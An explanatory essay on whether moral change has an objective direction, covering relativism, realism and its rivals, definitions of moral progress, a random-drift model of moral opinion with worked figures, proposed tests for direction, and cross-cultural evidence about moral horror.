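# Moral progress and moral relativism: does moral change have an objective direction?

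## The question and the distinctions it needs

Moral relativism, in its best-known form, is the view that moral judgments are true or false only by the standards of a particular society. Moral progress is change in a society's morality for the better. The two ideas are in tension because "for the better" seems to require a standard outside the society that has changed, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

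The Greek historian Herodotus (1920 translation), writing in the fifth century BC, tells a much-quoted story about moral difference. Darius, king of Persia, asked the Greeks at his court what price they would take to eat their dead fathers. They answered that no price would persuade them. He then called in some Indians, the Callatiae, who customarily ate their dead parents, and asked them, with the Greeks listening, what would persuade them to burn the bodies instead. The Callatiae cried aloud and told him not to speak of it. Both peoples showed moral horror, a strong, unreflective revulsion at an act that feels wrong and not merely unpleasant.

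The same kind of gap can open within one society over time. The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) remarks that slave-owners could write the American Declaration of Independence in a country where chattel slavery was part of the recognized social order. Most Americans now find slavery abhorrent.

Few readers would say that the Greeks were morally ahead of or behind the Callatiae, but most would say that a society that has given up slavery has moved forward. The question is whether moving forward means anything more than moving closer to our own moral views.

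### Four claims about moral history

Someone who says that morality has advanced may mean that morals have changed, converged across societies, improved, or moved toward a truth that holds for everyone. People easily confuse these claims. The last is the one relativists reject, and it does not follow from the other three.

The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict (1934), in *Anthropology and the Abnormal*, points out that Catholic Europe once treated ecstatic trance as a mark of sainthood, while in the America of her day even a mild mystic seemed abnormal. Opinion changed greatly, but it would be odd to infer from the change alone that it moved toward the truth about mystics or away from it. Moral change with no tendency toward any end point is called moral drift, and it too would produce a long record of change.

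Convergence doesn't guarantee truth either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a ball shot out of a curved tube, which many people expect to keep curving, although it flies straight. Moral agreement could be a similar shared mistake. If a slaveholding empire had conquered the whole world in the eighteenth century and taught everyone its opinions, humanity would have converged on accepting slavery. Benedict said something similar about the modern West, whose customs had spread over a couple of continents for "various historical reasons" and had come to look inevitable to the people who lived by them. Convergence might still be evidence of truth if discovery explains it better than conquest or imitation does, but showing this takes further argument. Movement toward truth is also possible without convergence, since one society could get closer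 to the truth while its neighbours moved away from it.

Improvement seems closer to what is meant by an objective direction, but it too can happen without moral truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher treats moral rules as a kind of social technology. He argues that early human groups repeatedly suffered "altruism failures", in which members disregarded one another's interests, and that groups that learned to follow rules against this coped better in harsh conditions. For Kitcher, progress means refining such rules so that they prevent these failures more effectively. On this account, rules can improve without matching any objective values, just as ploughs can improve without matching some ideal plough.

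Even someone who believes in moral truth should keep the two claims apart. If a planter frees his slaves because hired hands have become cheaper, the world is better but his moral beliefs have not changed. Defining "improved" as "improved by the one correct standard" does make improvement imply that there is a truth to approach, but anyone who uses this definition has assumed that truth and cannot claim to have found it in the history.

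### Three kinds of relativism

The word "relativism" also covers several theses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) distinguishes an empirical, a metaethical and a normative thesis. Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true.

Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than their agreements. Anthropologists could in principle refute it.

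Metaethical relativism is the view that moral judgments are true, or justified, only relative to the standards of some group. "Polygamy is wrong" might then be true relative to one society and false relative to another, but neither true nor false absolutely. The claim about justification is harmless if it means only that people in different societies have different evidence and so may reasonably believe different things. Relativists usually make the stronger claim that the standards of justification themselves differ and that reason cannot settle which are right.

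Relativists also differ over whose standards count. Appraiser relativists use the standards of the person judging, so a modern American speaks truly in calling the slavery of 1776 wrong, and a slaveholder of 1776 could have spoken truly in denying it. Agent relativists use the standards of the people being judged, which makes the modern American's verdict much harder to defend.

Normative relativism is a thesis about conduct, usually that we ought to tolerate people who act on moral views we reject when reason cannot resolve the disagreement. Most philosophers deny that it follows from the metaethical thesis, though many people think it does. "We ought to tolerate other societies" is itself a moral judgment, so on the metaethical view it too holds only relative to some group's standards, and it may be false relative to those of a conquering people.

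Herodotus uses the Darius story to make the descriptive claim and to warn against ridicule. He told it to prove that Cambyses, an earlier Persian king who mocked other people's religion and customs, was insane. He says that any nation asked to choose the best customs in the world would examine them all and pick its own, and he ends with a line from the poet Pindar, that custom is "lord of all". (According to a translator's note in another English version of Herodotus, Pindar meant something harsher, the natural law by which the strong prevail over the weak.) Herodotus does not say that burning the dead was right for Greeks and wrong for the Callatiae, although writers often read that claim into the story. Fricker (2013), in *Styles of Moral Relativism*, identifies the debatable assumption that leads people from the descriptive claim to this one, namely that relativity is the best explanation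 of diversity.

### What "slavery is wrong" could mean

Relativism is one of several positions on the status of moral judgments, and its rivals differ from one another about as much as they differ from it. The sentence "slavery is wrong" illustrates these differences.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what any person or culture thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this independence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever we think, and we could all be wrong about that. But its value of $1,000 depends on us, because it would be worth less if everyone thought it was. Realists think the wrongness of slavery is like the diamond's composition, so a whole society can be mistaken about slavery, and ours can be mistaken about other moral questions.

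Realists disagree about what kind of fact this is. Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are natural or social facts, which can have effects. A utilitarian of this kind, who identifies right action with the production of happiness, can say that slavery is wrong because of the misery it produces, and that this misery helped to end it. Philosophers dispute what makes a fact "natural". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* considers "known scientifically" as a minimal answer, but finds it problematic because there is no settled test for which methods are scientific. Non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts are not part of the causal, natural world and that we know them by reason or intuition. On their view, careful reflection lets us see that slavery is and always was wrong, but its wrongness could not have caused anyone to abolish it. This difference matters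 a good deal for explaining why moral opinion changes.

Constructivism denies that moral truths are independent of moral thinkers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. A constructivist can say that slavery is wrong because no one choosing principles under those conditions would agree to one that permits it. The slaveholder's actual opinion doesn't affect this verdict, and the verdict holds for everyone if the conditions yield the same result for every rational agent. A constructivist may therefore accept a universal moral truth without being a realist, so realism and relativism are not the only options.

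Expressivists hold that someone who calls slavery wrong is condemning it, possibly wholeheartedly, rather than reporting a fact about it. A. J. Ayer gave a blunt early version of this view, on which "Stealing money is wrong" does no more than "Stealing money!!" said in a special tone of disapproval. But people also use moral sentences without condemning anything. Someone undecided about slavery can still say "if slavery is wrong, then so is investing in it", and it is not obvious how to apply Ayer's translation to the clause after "if".

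Error theorists agree with realists that "slavery is wrong" is meant to state a fact, but they think it fails to do so because there are no moral facts. The usual comparison is with an atheist's view of claims about God. The philosophy database PhilPapers uses slavery to illustrate the view, on which we project our feelings onto a morally void world when we judge slavery immoral. An error theorist can loathe slavery and work against it, and also thinks the slaveholder's claim to a moral right over his slaves was false.

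Antirealism, taken broadly, covers every view that denies mind-independent moral truths or denies that we can know them. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word more narrowly and calls the denial of moral knowledge scepticism.) Metaethical relativism, as defined above, is antirealist because it makes moral truth depend on a group's standards. A realist could still accept a view that resembles relativism, such as that different castes have different duties, if this is simply how the universe is and doesn't depend on anybody's standards.

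*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to the PhilPapers *Survey Results*, 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward antirealism. About a thousand of them answered a more specific question, which allowed more than one choice. Naturalist realism drew 32%, non-naturalism 27%, constructivism 21%, expressivism 11% and error theory 5%. Relativism was not an option. These figures don't show who is right, and English-speaking philosophers don't represent the world's moral cultures. They do show that realism is widely held among the philosophers surveyed and that realists disagree about the nature of moral facts.

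### How the debate arose

Philosophers knew about moral diversity long before they argued over relativism. Ancient philosophers more often responded to it with scepticism, the view that nobody has moral knowledge, than with relativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral philosophers before the twentieth century did not generally feel obliged to take a position on relativism. Fricker argues persuasively that Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French essayist, was mocking his countrymen when he wrote that each man calls barbarism whatever is not his own practice, a line that can sound relativist. Montaigne was not a relativist, since in the same essay he ranks barbarities by what he calls the laws of reason. He judges it "more barbarous to eat a man alive than to eat him dead", criticising the torture that French Catholics and Protestants were inflicting on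 one another.

Belief in progress took hold in the eighteenth century. The French writers Turgot and Condorcet thought that scientific discovery and political freedom strengthened each other, and that even wars and errors could be part of long-term improvement. Hegel went further and made progress the inner logic of history, with freedom developing from the "Oriental despotism" of China, India and Persia, through Greece and Rome, to the constitutional monarchy of Prussia, where he lived. Marx kept the idea that history has a goal but replaced Hegel's Spirit with the growth of productive forces. On the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours, though others dispute it, Kant more cautiously held that progress is possible, given reason and good institutions, but that nothing guarantees it.

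Anthropologists led the criticism of such rankings. In *The Mind of Primitive Man*, Franz Boas (1911) rejected the assumption that all peoples pass through one general sequence of cultural stages. He argued that we value our own civilization because we grew up in it, and that there may be others "of no less value than ours" whose worth we cannot appreciate from outside. But Boas was not a simple relativist, because the same book describes how fellowship gradually widened from the horde to the tribe to the nation and how people came to value human life more. It adds that this development has not reached its final stage. His student Benedict went further, writing that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits" and that "it is morally good" and "it is habitual" have historically meant the same thing. Even she thought it quite possible that comparing cultures would reveal a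 small core of right and wrong shared by all humans.

In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing a declaration of human rights, its Commission on Human Rights received the American Anthropological Association's statement, which mentions that slave owners wrote the Declaration of Independence. Melville Herskovits, another student of Boas, wrote the statement. It went out under the name of the association's Executive Board, though the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) describes it as work Herskovits did in a personal capacity. In it, Herskovits asserts that no technique for evaluating cultures qualitatively has been discovered and that "standards and values are relative to the culture from which they derive", and he asks for a declaration that recognises people's right to live by their own traditions.

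*Anthropologists and moral relativism*, a Pomona College teaching handout, finds three arguments in the American Anthropological Association's 1947 statement on human rights: that some values are universal and leaving other peoples alone is the best way to realise them, that Europeans have behaved so badly that we should put barriers in their way, and that each culture has its own moral standards. The third argument is relativism, and it fits poorly with the first, because if all standards are local, so is the standard that forbids one people to override another's. The association has since changed its position. Its 1999 declaration accepts an ethical responsibility "to protest and oppose" when any society denies its own members or others the chance to realise their humanity, and its 2020 statement calls human rights inherent in human existence.

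Anthropology was one of several things that had weakened the older faith in progress by the middle of the twentieth century. Ruiz de Lira (2024), in *Moral Progress*, blames first its association with colonial projects of "civilizing the barbarians" and then the two world wars. Philosophers have returned to the subject over the past decade or so, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the gains of civil rights movements and the fear of losing them to illiberal populism. They now mostly defend a modest view, that progress is possible, local and reversible. The standard examples are the abolition of slavery and the extension of the vote to women, and Ruiz de Lira holds that all plausible moral and political views should count such changes as advances. A relativist will ask who decides which views are plausible, and whether a slaveholder's view was already implausible in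 1776 or is only implausible now.

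## What moral progress is, and why any past looks worse from the present

Historical records can establish that a society has changed, but not that the change was for the better. For instance, homicide rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold since the mid-fifteenth century, according to Buchanan and Powell in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). Philosophers who define moral progress differ mainly over how much they include in the meaning of "for the better".

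### Competing definitions

Jamieson (2002), in *Is There Progress in Morality?*, gives a minimal definition, on which moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one or when right acts become more common. Either can happen without the other. A vaccine that saves a million children makes the world better even if nobody behaves any better, and people in a famine may share more fairly than ever while their situation gets worse. Both cases count as progress under Jamieson's definition. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress: an Introduction*, define progress only as improvement in the state of affairs and treat the spread of right acts as one way of measuring it.

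The definition doesn't require us to rank all societies. If we know that A is better than B, we can call a move from B to A progress even if we have no idea how C compares with either. Jamieson doesn't count it as moral progress if a world gains one slightly happy person and everyone else stays exactly as happy, since "we cannot simply breed our way to moral progress". Jamieson also excludes a brief improvement that makes a rapid collapse possible. Musschenga and Meynen add that the earlier state must be causally linked to the later one. An architect who changes a design at random and happens to end up with a better house has not made progress in designing it. By the same reasoning, a society that arrived at the moral truth by chance would not have made progress, even though its opinions had improved.

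Jamieson leaves "better" undefined, and Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), thinks this is right. Sauer criticises the philosopher Ruth Macklin, who in 1977 made two values part of the concept itself, so that a society is more advanced if it tolerates less suffering and if it gives more recognition to human dignity. Sauer shares both values, but argues that someone who rejected them would be wrong about morality, not confused about what "moral progress" means. This seems correct, since a Spartan who thought pity for the weak was a sign of decline would still understand the phrase.

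Moody-Adams (1999) makes a more demanding proposal in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, that progress in moral belief is a deeper grasp of moral concepts people already have. For example, people who have applied the idea of equality only among men come to see that it covers women too. She doubts that anyone could adopt a moral concept wholly unconnected to their old ones, and she blames much past wrongdoing on a refusal to examine familiar practices, not on a lack of ideas. This view is attractive because it lets us judge people by their own standards. A slaveholder who signed a declaration that all men are created equal, for instance, violated a principle he had endorsed.

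Buchanan and Powell object that some moral concepts are new, such as natural rights and sexual harassment. The concept of sexual harassment let victims say what was wrong with how they had been treated. Buchanan and Powell also complain that Moody-Adams gives no test for telling a new concept from a deeper grasp of an old one. The complaint is fair, but it also weakens their own objection, because without such a test nobody can show that "sexual harassment" is a new concept rather than a fuller understanding of respect.

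Buchanan and Powell prefer to list kinds of moral progress, and they name ten. People may comply better with valid moral norms, form better moral concepts, understand the virtues better, act from better motives or reason more consistently. They may stop condemning harmless acts, such as lending money at interest or marrying across racial lines, and start condemning harmful ones, such as duelling or the burning of cats as public entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris. They may also better understand which beings matter morally, what justice covers and what morality is. Buchanan and Powell intend the list to correct the popular idea that progress consists in widening the circle of moral concern. Sometimes progress narrows the circle, as when people stop sacrificing human interests to the supposed interests of a sacred object.

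The authors call the list provisional because human beings have often been wrong about morality and have no reason to think they have escaped the causes of their errors. The list helps show where to look for progress, but every entry contains a word like "better", "valid" or "proper", so someone who disputes our standards will dispute the entries too.

### Belief, practice and overall direction

Sauer gives the example of American society becoming less racist over the past fifty years. Americans may have adopted better values, or they may have begun to live up to values they already professed. Moody-Adams describes progress in practice as putting a deepened moral understanding into effect in behaviour or institutions, which suggests that the understanding comes first. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, replies that belief and practice are too intertwined for that, and that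 progress comes mainly from changes in people's social and economic conditions and in what they are in a position to know. If practice often comes first, a change of belief is weaker evidence of moral discovery, because people who have given up a custom for other reasons may come to find it repellent whether or not it was wrong.

Buchanan and Powell reserve the fullest sense of "moral progress" for changes that improve people's moral capacities or result from using them. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free adult males in Roman territory. If he did it to raise taxes or find recruits, as some historians suspect, Buchanan and Powell would call it an improvement from a moral point of view but not moral progress in this full sense. Sauer finds the distinction artificial, because human cooperation and knowledge lie behind almost every improvement. He even counts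 the thirty-sevenfold fall in an American's risk of dying by lightning since the start of the twentieth century, which came from forecasting, medicine and safer buildings. His wide sense suits the question of whether life has got better, but it is too wide for the question of whether people have been discovering moral truths, because a fall in lightning deaths is no evidence about whether they have.

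Local gains also do not establish an overall direction. Kitcher points out that there is sometimes no common scale for weighing the ways a society has improved against the ways it has got worse. Musschenga and Meynen imagine a Latin American government that moves a people out of the Amazon rainforest to mine for gold. National welfare rises but a unique way of life disappears, and it is not clear how large a rise would make up for that loss. This does not trouble Moody-Adams, because she thinks that progress is always local and that we can recognise it without showing that all beliefs and practices are moving in the same direction. Her view is reasonable for deciding what to reform next, but it does not support the idea that moral history as a whole has a direction.

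However, progress can have a direction without having a destination. Athletes can keep improving even if no perfect performance exists for them to reach. Kitcher distinguishes progress toward a goal from what he calls pragmatic progress, which means solving some of the problems of one's present state. According to Temple University's summary of one of his lectures, he thinks scientific progress is pragmatic. Buchanan and Powell likewise think of moral progress as improvement on the status quo with no endpoint in view. On this view, people who believe in progress don't have to describe a perfect society, but they still have to say what counts as a problem, and people whose interests conflict will give different answers.

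### The circularity problem

All these definitions leave us judging the past by some standard, and the standard we use has a history of its own. The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. To judge that a moral change was an improvement, we must apply a moral standard.
2. The standard we apply is one we hold largely because the change took place.
3. If opinion had moved the other way, we would now hold the opposite standard and approve of that movement instead.
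4. So our approval of the change is no evidence that it was an improvement.

The conclusion is only that our approval of the change does not show that it was an improvement. The change may still have been one. Musschenga and Meynen remark that most Dutch people today would agree that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but they doubt that the sixteenth-century Dutch would agree.

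Many philosophers start from cases that almost nobody now disputes, above all the abolition of slavery. *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, defends this practice by treating wide agreement as good but defeasible evidence, much as several people's agreement about when a meeting starts is evidence of the time. The post adds that many people condemned slavery while it still existed, and that its defenders were mostly those who profited from it or held false beliefs about race. This counts somewhat against the second premise, because the standard is older than the change, but it isn't enough to refute it. Past societies contained minorities of many kinds, and if a different one had won, we would now think its members had seen the truth early. Agreement produced by the victory therefore can't show that the right side won.

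Sauer replies that the same circularity arises in every field. We judge old astronomy by present astronomy too, and he asks what other criteria we could use. But astronomers of any school can check whether an eclipse occurs at the predicted hour, and a failed prediction counts against the theory behind it. Moral views have no obvious equivalent test.

His other reply is better. If a society of chess players woke up one morning as poker players, it would be arbitrary for them to look down on chess. In a second story, some chess players find the game unsatisfying, try out a few rules from poker, find that these suit more people, and keep going, while neighbouring societies begin to copy them. Sauer thinks that moral history resembles the second story, in which the later standard grew out of the earlier one through experience. Growing out of an earlier standard is not enough, because a society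 that changed its views at random, one at a time, would also get from the old standard to the new one by small steps. People would also need to have had reasons for the steps, by their own standards at the time. Sauer believes they did, and compares this to the rise of modern biology within a religious outlook that had proved unsustainable by its own standards. Moody-Adams's account fits well here. But a slaveholder who notices that he also believes in equality can restore consistency by giving up either the slaves or the belief.

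Another response is to define progress by how a change happens instead of by where it leads. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi identifies progress with learning from experience and solving problems. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, objects that we can't pick out the learning without already knowing what is true or right. Supporters of Donald Trump say experience has taught them to restrict immigration. Fuerstein thinks they have unlearned something, but admits he thinks this because he rejects their moral and factual views. Requiring people to face the facts doesn't help either, because a person can accept that traditional gender roles are a human invention and still want to live by them. Fuerstein's own alternative, which he takes from the American philosopher John Dewey, measures progress by people's informed and reflective satisfaction with their social order.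 He concedes that this measure rests on liberal principles.

One could also compare the conditions in which people formed the old and new judgments. Buchanan and Powell retell Tocqueville's story of a French noblewoman of the old regime who wrote to her daughter as an affectionate grandmother, then mentioned approvingly that the leader of a local tax protest had died on the wheel and that thirteen others had been hanged. They argue that extreme inequality disables sympathy in this way and also produces false evidence. A society that denies women an education will see few learned women and conclude that women cannot learn. This last point does not beg the question, because both sides can check whether women can learn. The point about sympathy is less neutral, since it assumes that sympathy is a guide to what is right and not a distraction from it. Buchanan and Powell themselves say that people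 can best decide whether human rights are an advance when they already enjoy those rights to some degree. A critic will reply that this favors judges whose views the change has already shaped.

The philosopher Nicholas Smyth tries to avoid the circle. According to the APA post, he argues that support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance is highest where people are materially secure, educated and well connected with one another. We would expect these conditions to help mathematicians and scientists reach the truth, so it would be odd if poverty, ignorance and isolation were better for moral judgment. His argument has the advantage of not relying on the disputed values, but it assumes that moral judgment is like mathematics in the relevant way, which an antirealist denies. Security and education influence tastes as well as beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that the tastes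 of secure and educated people are true.

### A model of drift

Moral change could look like progress even if it had no direction. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this worry through an invented sceptic named Subhan. If someone measures progress only by how close earlier views are to his present ones, his views could follow a random walk, with each step determined by chance, and he would still see what looks like inevitable progress.

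A society has a view on each of many yes-or-no moral questions, such as whether one person may own another, or whether lending at interest is wrong. In each century each view flips with probability p, regardless of its content and of what happens to the other views. Let A(t) be the expected share of questions on which the society of t centuries ago agreed with the society of today. Going back one more century, a view matches today's either if it matched before and there was no flip, or if it did not match and there was one:

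A(t + 1) = (1 − p) × A(t) + p × (1 − A(t))

Since today's society agrees with itself completely, A(0) = 1, and the solution is

A(t) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2p)^t

With p = 0.1, so that one view in ten changes each century, the figures are as follows.

| Centuries from the present | Expected agreement with the present |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 51% |

The further back an observer in this society looks, the more errors he sees in his ancestors' views, until they seem right only about half the time. Reading forward from the distant past, he sees a long moral improvement that seems to speed up. Agreement with the present rises by little more than one percentage point from ten centuries ago to nine centuries ago, and by ten points in the last century, although views flip at the same rate throughout. Drift alone can therefore produce the impression that moral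 progress has accelerated lately.

By the same formula, people five centuries from now can be expected to agree with this observer on 66% of the questions, so they would look as bad to him as his ancestors of five centuries ago. If he counts the last century as progress because it brought society closer to his views, he has to count the next one as decline. Yudkowsky makes fun of this standard by imagining someone who charts how the past's difference from the present shrinks over time, extends the line, and concludes that the future will differ from the present even less than the present does.

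The model is an illustration, and no one has measured p. Real opinions do not flip independently, because people who change their minds about slavery are likely to change them about race as well, and some rules, such as those against killing one's neighbours, hardly flip at all. The future would also look worse to us if opinion were moving steadily toward the truth rather than drifting. Our descendants would correct our mistakes, and we would take the corrections for errors because we don't think our views are mistaken. The past and the future look worse from the present whenever opinions change, so we can't tell from this whether the change is drift or progress.

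Yudkowsky's partial answer to his sceptic is that we do not really believe we are the high point of moral progress. He is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for example, and can easily imagine a later civilisation that regards them as persons and condemns ours. The people in the model could not have this thought, because they have answers to moral questions but no doubts or reasons. But Yudkowsky admits that being able to imagine wiser descendants does not show that past changes made anyone wiser. He also does not think we can settle the matter by naming a standard, such as people helping one another more. We can still sensibly ask whether a world in which everyone helps all the time would be the best one, so we seem to have some further notion of better in mind. And if progress just is the spread of democracy, we need to explain how people who had no idea of democracy as a good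 thing came to have that idea. He asks for evidence of direction in how people acquire ideals, and for an account of the mechanism.

### Four tests for direction

Drift has consequences beyond how the past looks, and we can check some of them. Four kinds of evidence would count against it: agreement between societies that did not copy each other, successful forecasts, few reversals, and change against the interests of the people who change.

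Suppose two societies in the model start out in complete agreement, then lose contact and keep flipping their answers independently. After five centuries they should agree on only 55% of the questions, the same share on which one society would agree with its own answers from ten centuries earlier. If isolated societies instead moved closer together on many questions, that would be hard to explain by drift. Agreement between societies in contact is much weaker evidence against drift.

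Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, makes this point in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue arguing against the philosopher Michael Huemer. Huemer takes the worldwide spread of liberal values as evidence that people are discovering moral truths. One speaker observes that hardly anyone used to wear neckties and that important people now wear them in France, Russia, China and Nigeria, yet no one infers that ties are the objectively correct fashion choice. When the other speaker asks about civilisations that arrived at the same values independently, she answers that India did not become a parliamentary democracy independently of Britain.

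But people imitate for different reasons. Handwashing spread from a few hospitals to surgeons all over the world because it works. So if societies copied their moral views from one another, those views may still be true, but agreement among a hundred countries may amount to only one or two independent pieces of evidence. Imitation also differs from drift, because when everyone copies the richest or most powerful country, opinion moves in a direction, though perhaps one that depends on who happens to be powerful.

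Forecasts are in principle a cleaner test. In a drifting society, the best forecast for any view is that it will stay the same, and nobody can know which views will be the exceptions. With p = 0.1, someone who picks five views in advance has one chance in 100,000 of seeing all five flip in the next century. Alexander's dialogue includes an imaginary forecast that fails. Western countries did little colonising before about 1450 and a great deal in the centuries after it, so someone reasoning like Huemer in 1750 might have concluded that history was moving toward colonialism. This is a good reason not to trust a trend just because it is long. It is weaker evidence of drift, because the growth of empires was a change in what states did, and they may have had motives other than a new moral conviction. The opposing speaker fairly replies that the emancipation of slaves, free speech, women's rights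 and the end of empire seem to be connected by a principle that would let someone who grasped it predict the later changes from the earlier ones.

Forecasts can also distinguish moral change that comes from further thought from change that comes when a principle becomes easy to follow. Yudkowsky imagines a future in which further moral thought has led people to count chimpanzees as persons. Alexander's speaker also expects a sudden respect for animal rights, but only once someone invents meat grown in vats and the principle requires no sacrifice. If most people turned against factory farming while meat from animals was still the cheap option, that would count against her explanation.

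If views drift with p = 0.1, about 41% of those that change at all over ten centuries will also change back at least once. The figure is 20% over five centuries and only about 5% over two. So even if the great liberal changes of the last two hundred years have mostly held, that is consistent with drift, and a real test needs a much longer record. It also needs a rule for what counts as a reversal. In Alexander's dialogue, one speaker argues that Mao was more liberal than the fifteenth-century Yongle Emperor because Mao at least claimed to be working for everybody's freedom. The other speaker finds this an odd thing to insist on "when you are sitting atop a pile of skulls". Whether this history contains a reversal may depend on whether we judge it by professed values or by deaths.

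The last test compares how often people adopt moral views that hurt them with how often they adopt views that help them. In the model, the two should be about equal, because flips have nothing to do with anyone's interests. We would suspect self-interest if people mainly adopted views that helped them, but if they regularly adopted views that hurt them, we would need another explanation, and the force of moral reasons would be a candidate. Buchanan and Powell note that campaigners against slavery, cruel punishments and the mistreatment of animals typically made moral appeals despite strong self-interested opposition.

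The sceptical speaker in Alexander's dialogue gives a reason for caution about such cases. She says that rich people seldom shoplift because they would gain so little by it, and that the American states that took the moral view of slavery were the ones where the climate was unsuitable for cotton. She exaggerates, since some people in every region suffered greatly for opposing slavery. But she is right that the relevant losses are those of the people who changed their minds. Planters lost a lot of money through abolition, but the northern voters who outvoted them may have given up nothing.

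### Is moral change like learning?

In *Testing Moral Progress* (2015), also a reply to Huemer, the economist Robin Hanson asks what moral history should look like if people were rationally learning moral truths. He draws three consequences and thinks history fits them badly.

The rate of moral change should track the rate at which people get relevant information, whether from experience or from careful thought. Anyone who says that morals have changed faster lately must explain why people have been learning faster. A plausible explanation is that the last two centuries brought mass schooling, cheap print and much more contact between peoples, which gave people more to think about. Some of the apparent acceleration may also be the illusion that the drift model produces.

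People should also learn from one another. If I know that millions of thoughtful foreigners disagree with me, I should usually give their opinion more weight than my own reflections. Moral learning should then be worldwide, so it might explain changes in average opinion but not much of the difference between countries at a given time. Hanson has a point against simple accounts of moral change as discovery, though a believer in moral truth can reply that pride, censorship and vested interests keep people from learning from their neighbours. Hanson also says that "What we've seen is change, not convergence", and doubts that opinions are more alike now than they were thousands of years ago.

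His third consequence is that a rational learner's estimates should follow a random walk, whereas the moral changes Huemer describes are steady trends. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the defendant is guilty. If she expects tomorrow's witness to raise that figure on average, she should raise it today. The testimony may move her estimate up or down, but she can't expect it to rise on average. Steady movement in one direction looked like evidence against drift, but by this test it is evidence against rational learning.

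The argument holds for the juror's own expectations, but not for those of someone who knows the verdict. Say the witness has an 80% chance of incriminating the defendant if he is guilty and a 30% chance if he is innocent. Incriminating testimony will raise the juror's confidence in his guilt from 60% to 80%, and any other testimony will lower it to 30%. By her own estimate, the average is still 60%. But if the defendant is guilty, the average is 70%, so her confidence in a true claim tends to rise. A realist who thinks slavery was always wrong should therefore expect even perfectly rational people to have increasingly rejected it over time. Ordinary people also change their minds more slowly, and a true opinion can take generations to spread. Hanson's test keeps some force when the same trend appears on issue after issue, because a rational observer who had watched several liberal causes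 win should have moved ahead of the trend on the next one.

Hanson still accepts that there are steady trends, which he attributes to wealth, so he is not defending drift. He reports that one of the two main factors along which national values differ rises with a country's average wealth, and that an unusual jump in wealth comes with an unusual jump in that factor. He thinks that wealth mostly causes the values, and that between this explanation and moral learning "the choice isn't even close". If he is right, isolated societies that grew rich would come to agree, a forecaster who knew their growth rates could predict that agreement, and reversals would be rare while growth lasted. Moral opinion would then have a direction and pass at least three of the four tests without anyone having discovered a moral truth.

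Alexander ends in a similar place. His sceptical speaker points out that clothing has become plainer almost everywhere since Louis XIV, and gets her opponent to agree that rising wealth explains it, since jewels and furs stopped impressing people once the middle class could afford them. She wants to explain moral change the same way. When pressed on why concern about harm has survived while so many other values have faded, she concedes that it may always have been the value that would prevail if other things were equal, and that they are equal now for the first time. A disposition that all human beings share, and that emerges when hunger, disease and fear recede, would give moral history a direction rather than leave it to drift. A realist would still have to argue that what this disposition leads people to value is right whether or not they value it.

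## What different cultures find horrifying

If all humans share a moral disposition that emerges once life gets easier, people in very different societies should already agree about some acts. Researchers have tested this by describing the same act to people in different places and comparing their answers. Most ask what people condemn, which is easier to ask about than what horrifies them, although the two are not always the same.

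### Horror, disgust and condemnation

Moral horror includes a feeling that an act is wrong, which distinguishes it from plain disgust and fear. A student watching her first dissection may feel sick without thinking that anyone is doing wrong. A soldier can fear a barrage because it is dangerous, even if he thinks the enemy has every right to fire it. Moral horror also differs from considered condemnation, which needs no strong feeling. A tax lawyer may conclude after a week's study that a scheme is dishonest without being upset by it.

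People feel horror before they have reasons for it, and can go on feeling it without any. In a 1991 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues asked high school and college students about incest. Many judged it wrong whatever a country's laws or customs. They typically said that it was abnormal or went against biology, religion or tradition, and did not mention harm, injustice or anyone's rights.

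People who reflect more seem to condemn fewer things. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) compared American adults by their scores on a test of cognitive reflection, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. High scorers tended to reserve moral condemnation for acts that harm others, such as fraud and theft, while low scorers more often extended it to harmless breaches of norms. This is only a correlation, and it does not show that the high scorers felt less revulsion. They may have felt it without concluding that the act was wrong.

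### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

People can feel horror at what their society's code tells them to do, which suggests that horror is more than that code, learned early and mistaken for a feeling of their own. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses an example from Mark Twain's novel. Huck, a white boy from rural Missouri, where people treat owning slaves like owning anything else, is helping Jim escape from his owner, Miss Watson. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him because he thinks he is helping to rob Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in, feels better at once, and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Then Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tells them the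 man is white, and believes he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

Bennett points out that Huck has principles and arguments for giving Jim up, and against them only a feeling that he never tries to defend. It doesn't occur to him that slavery might be wrong. So his feeling can't simply be a copy of the code he learned.

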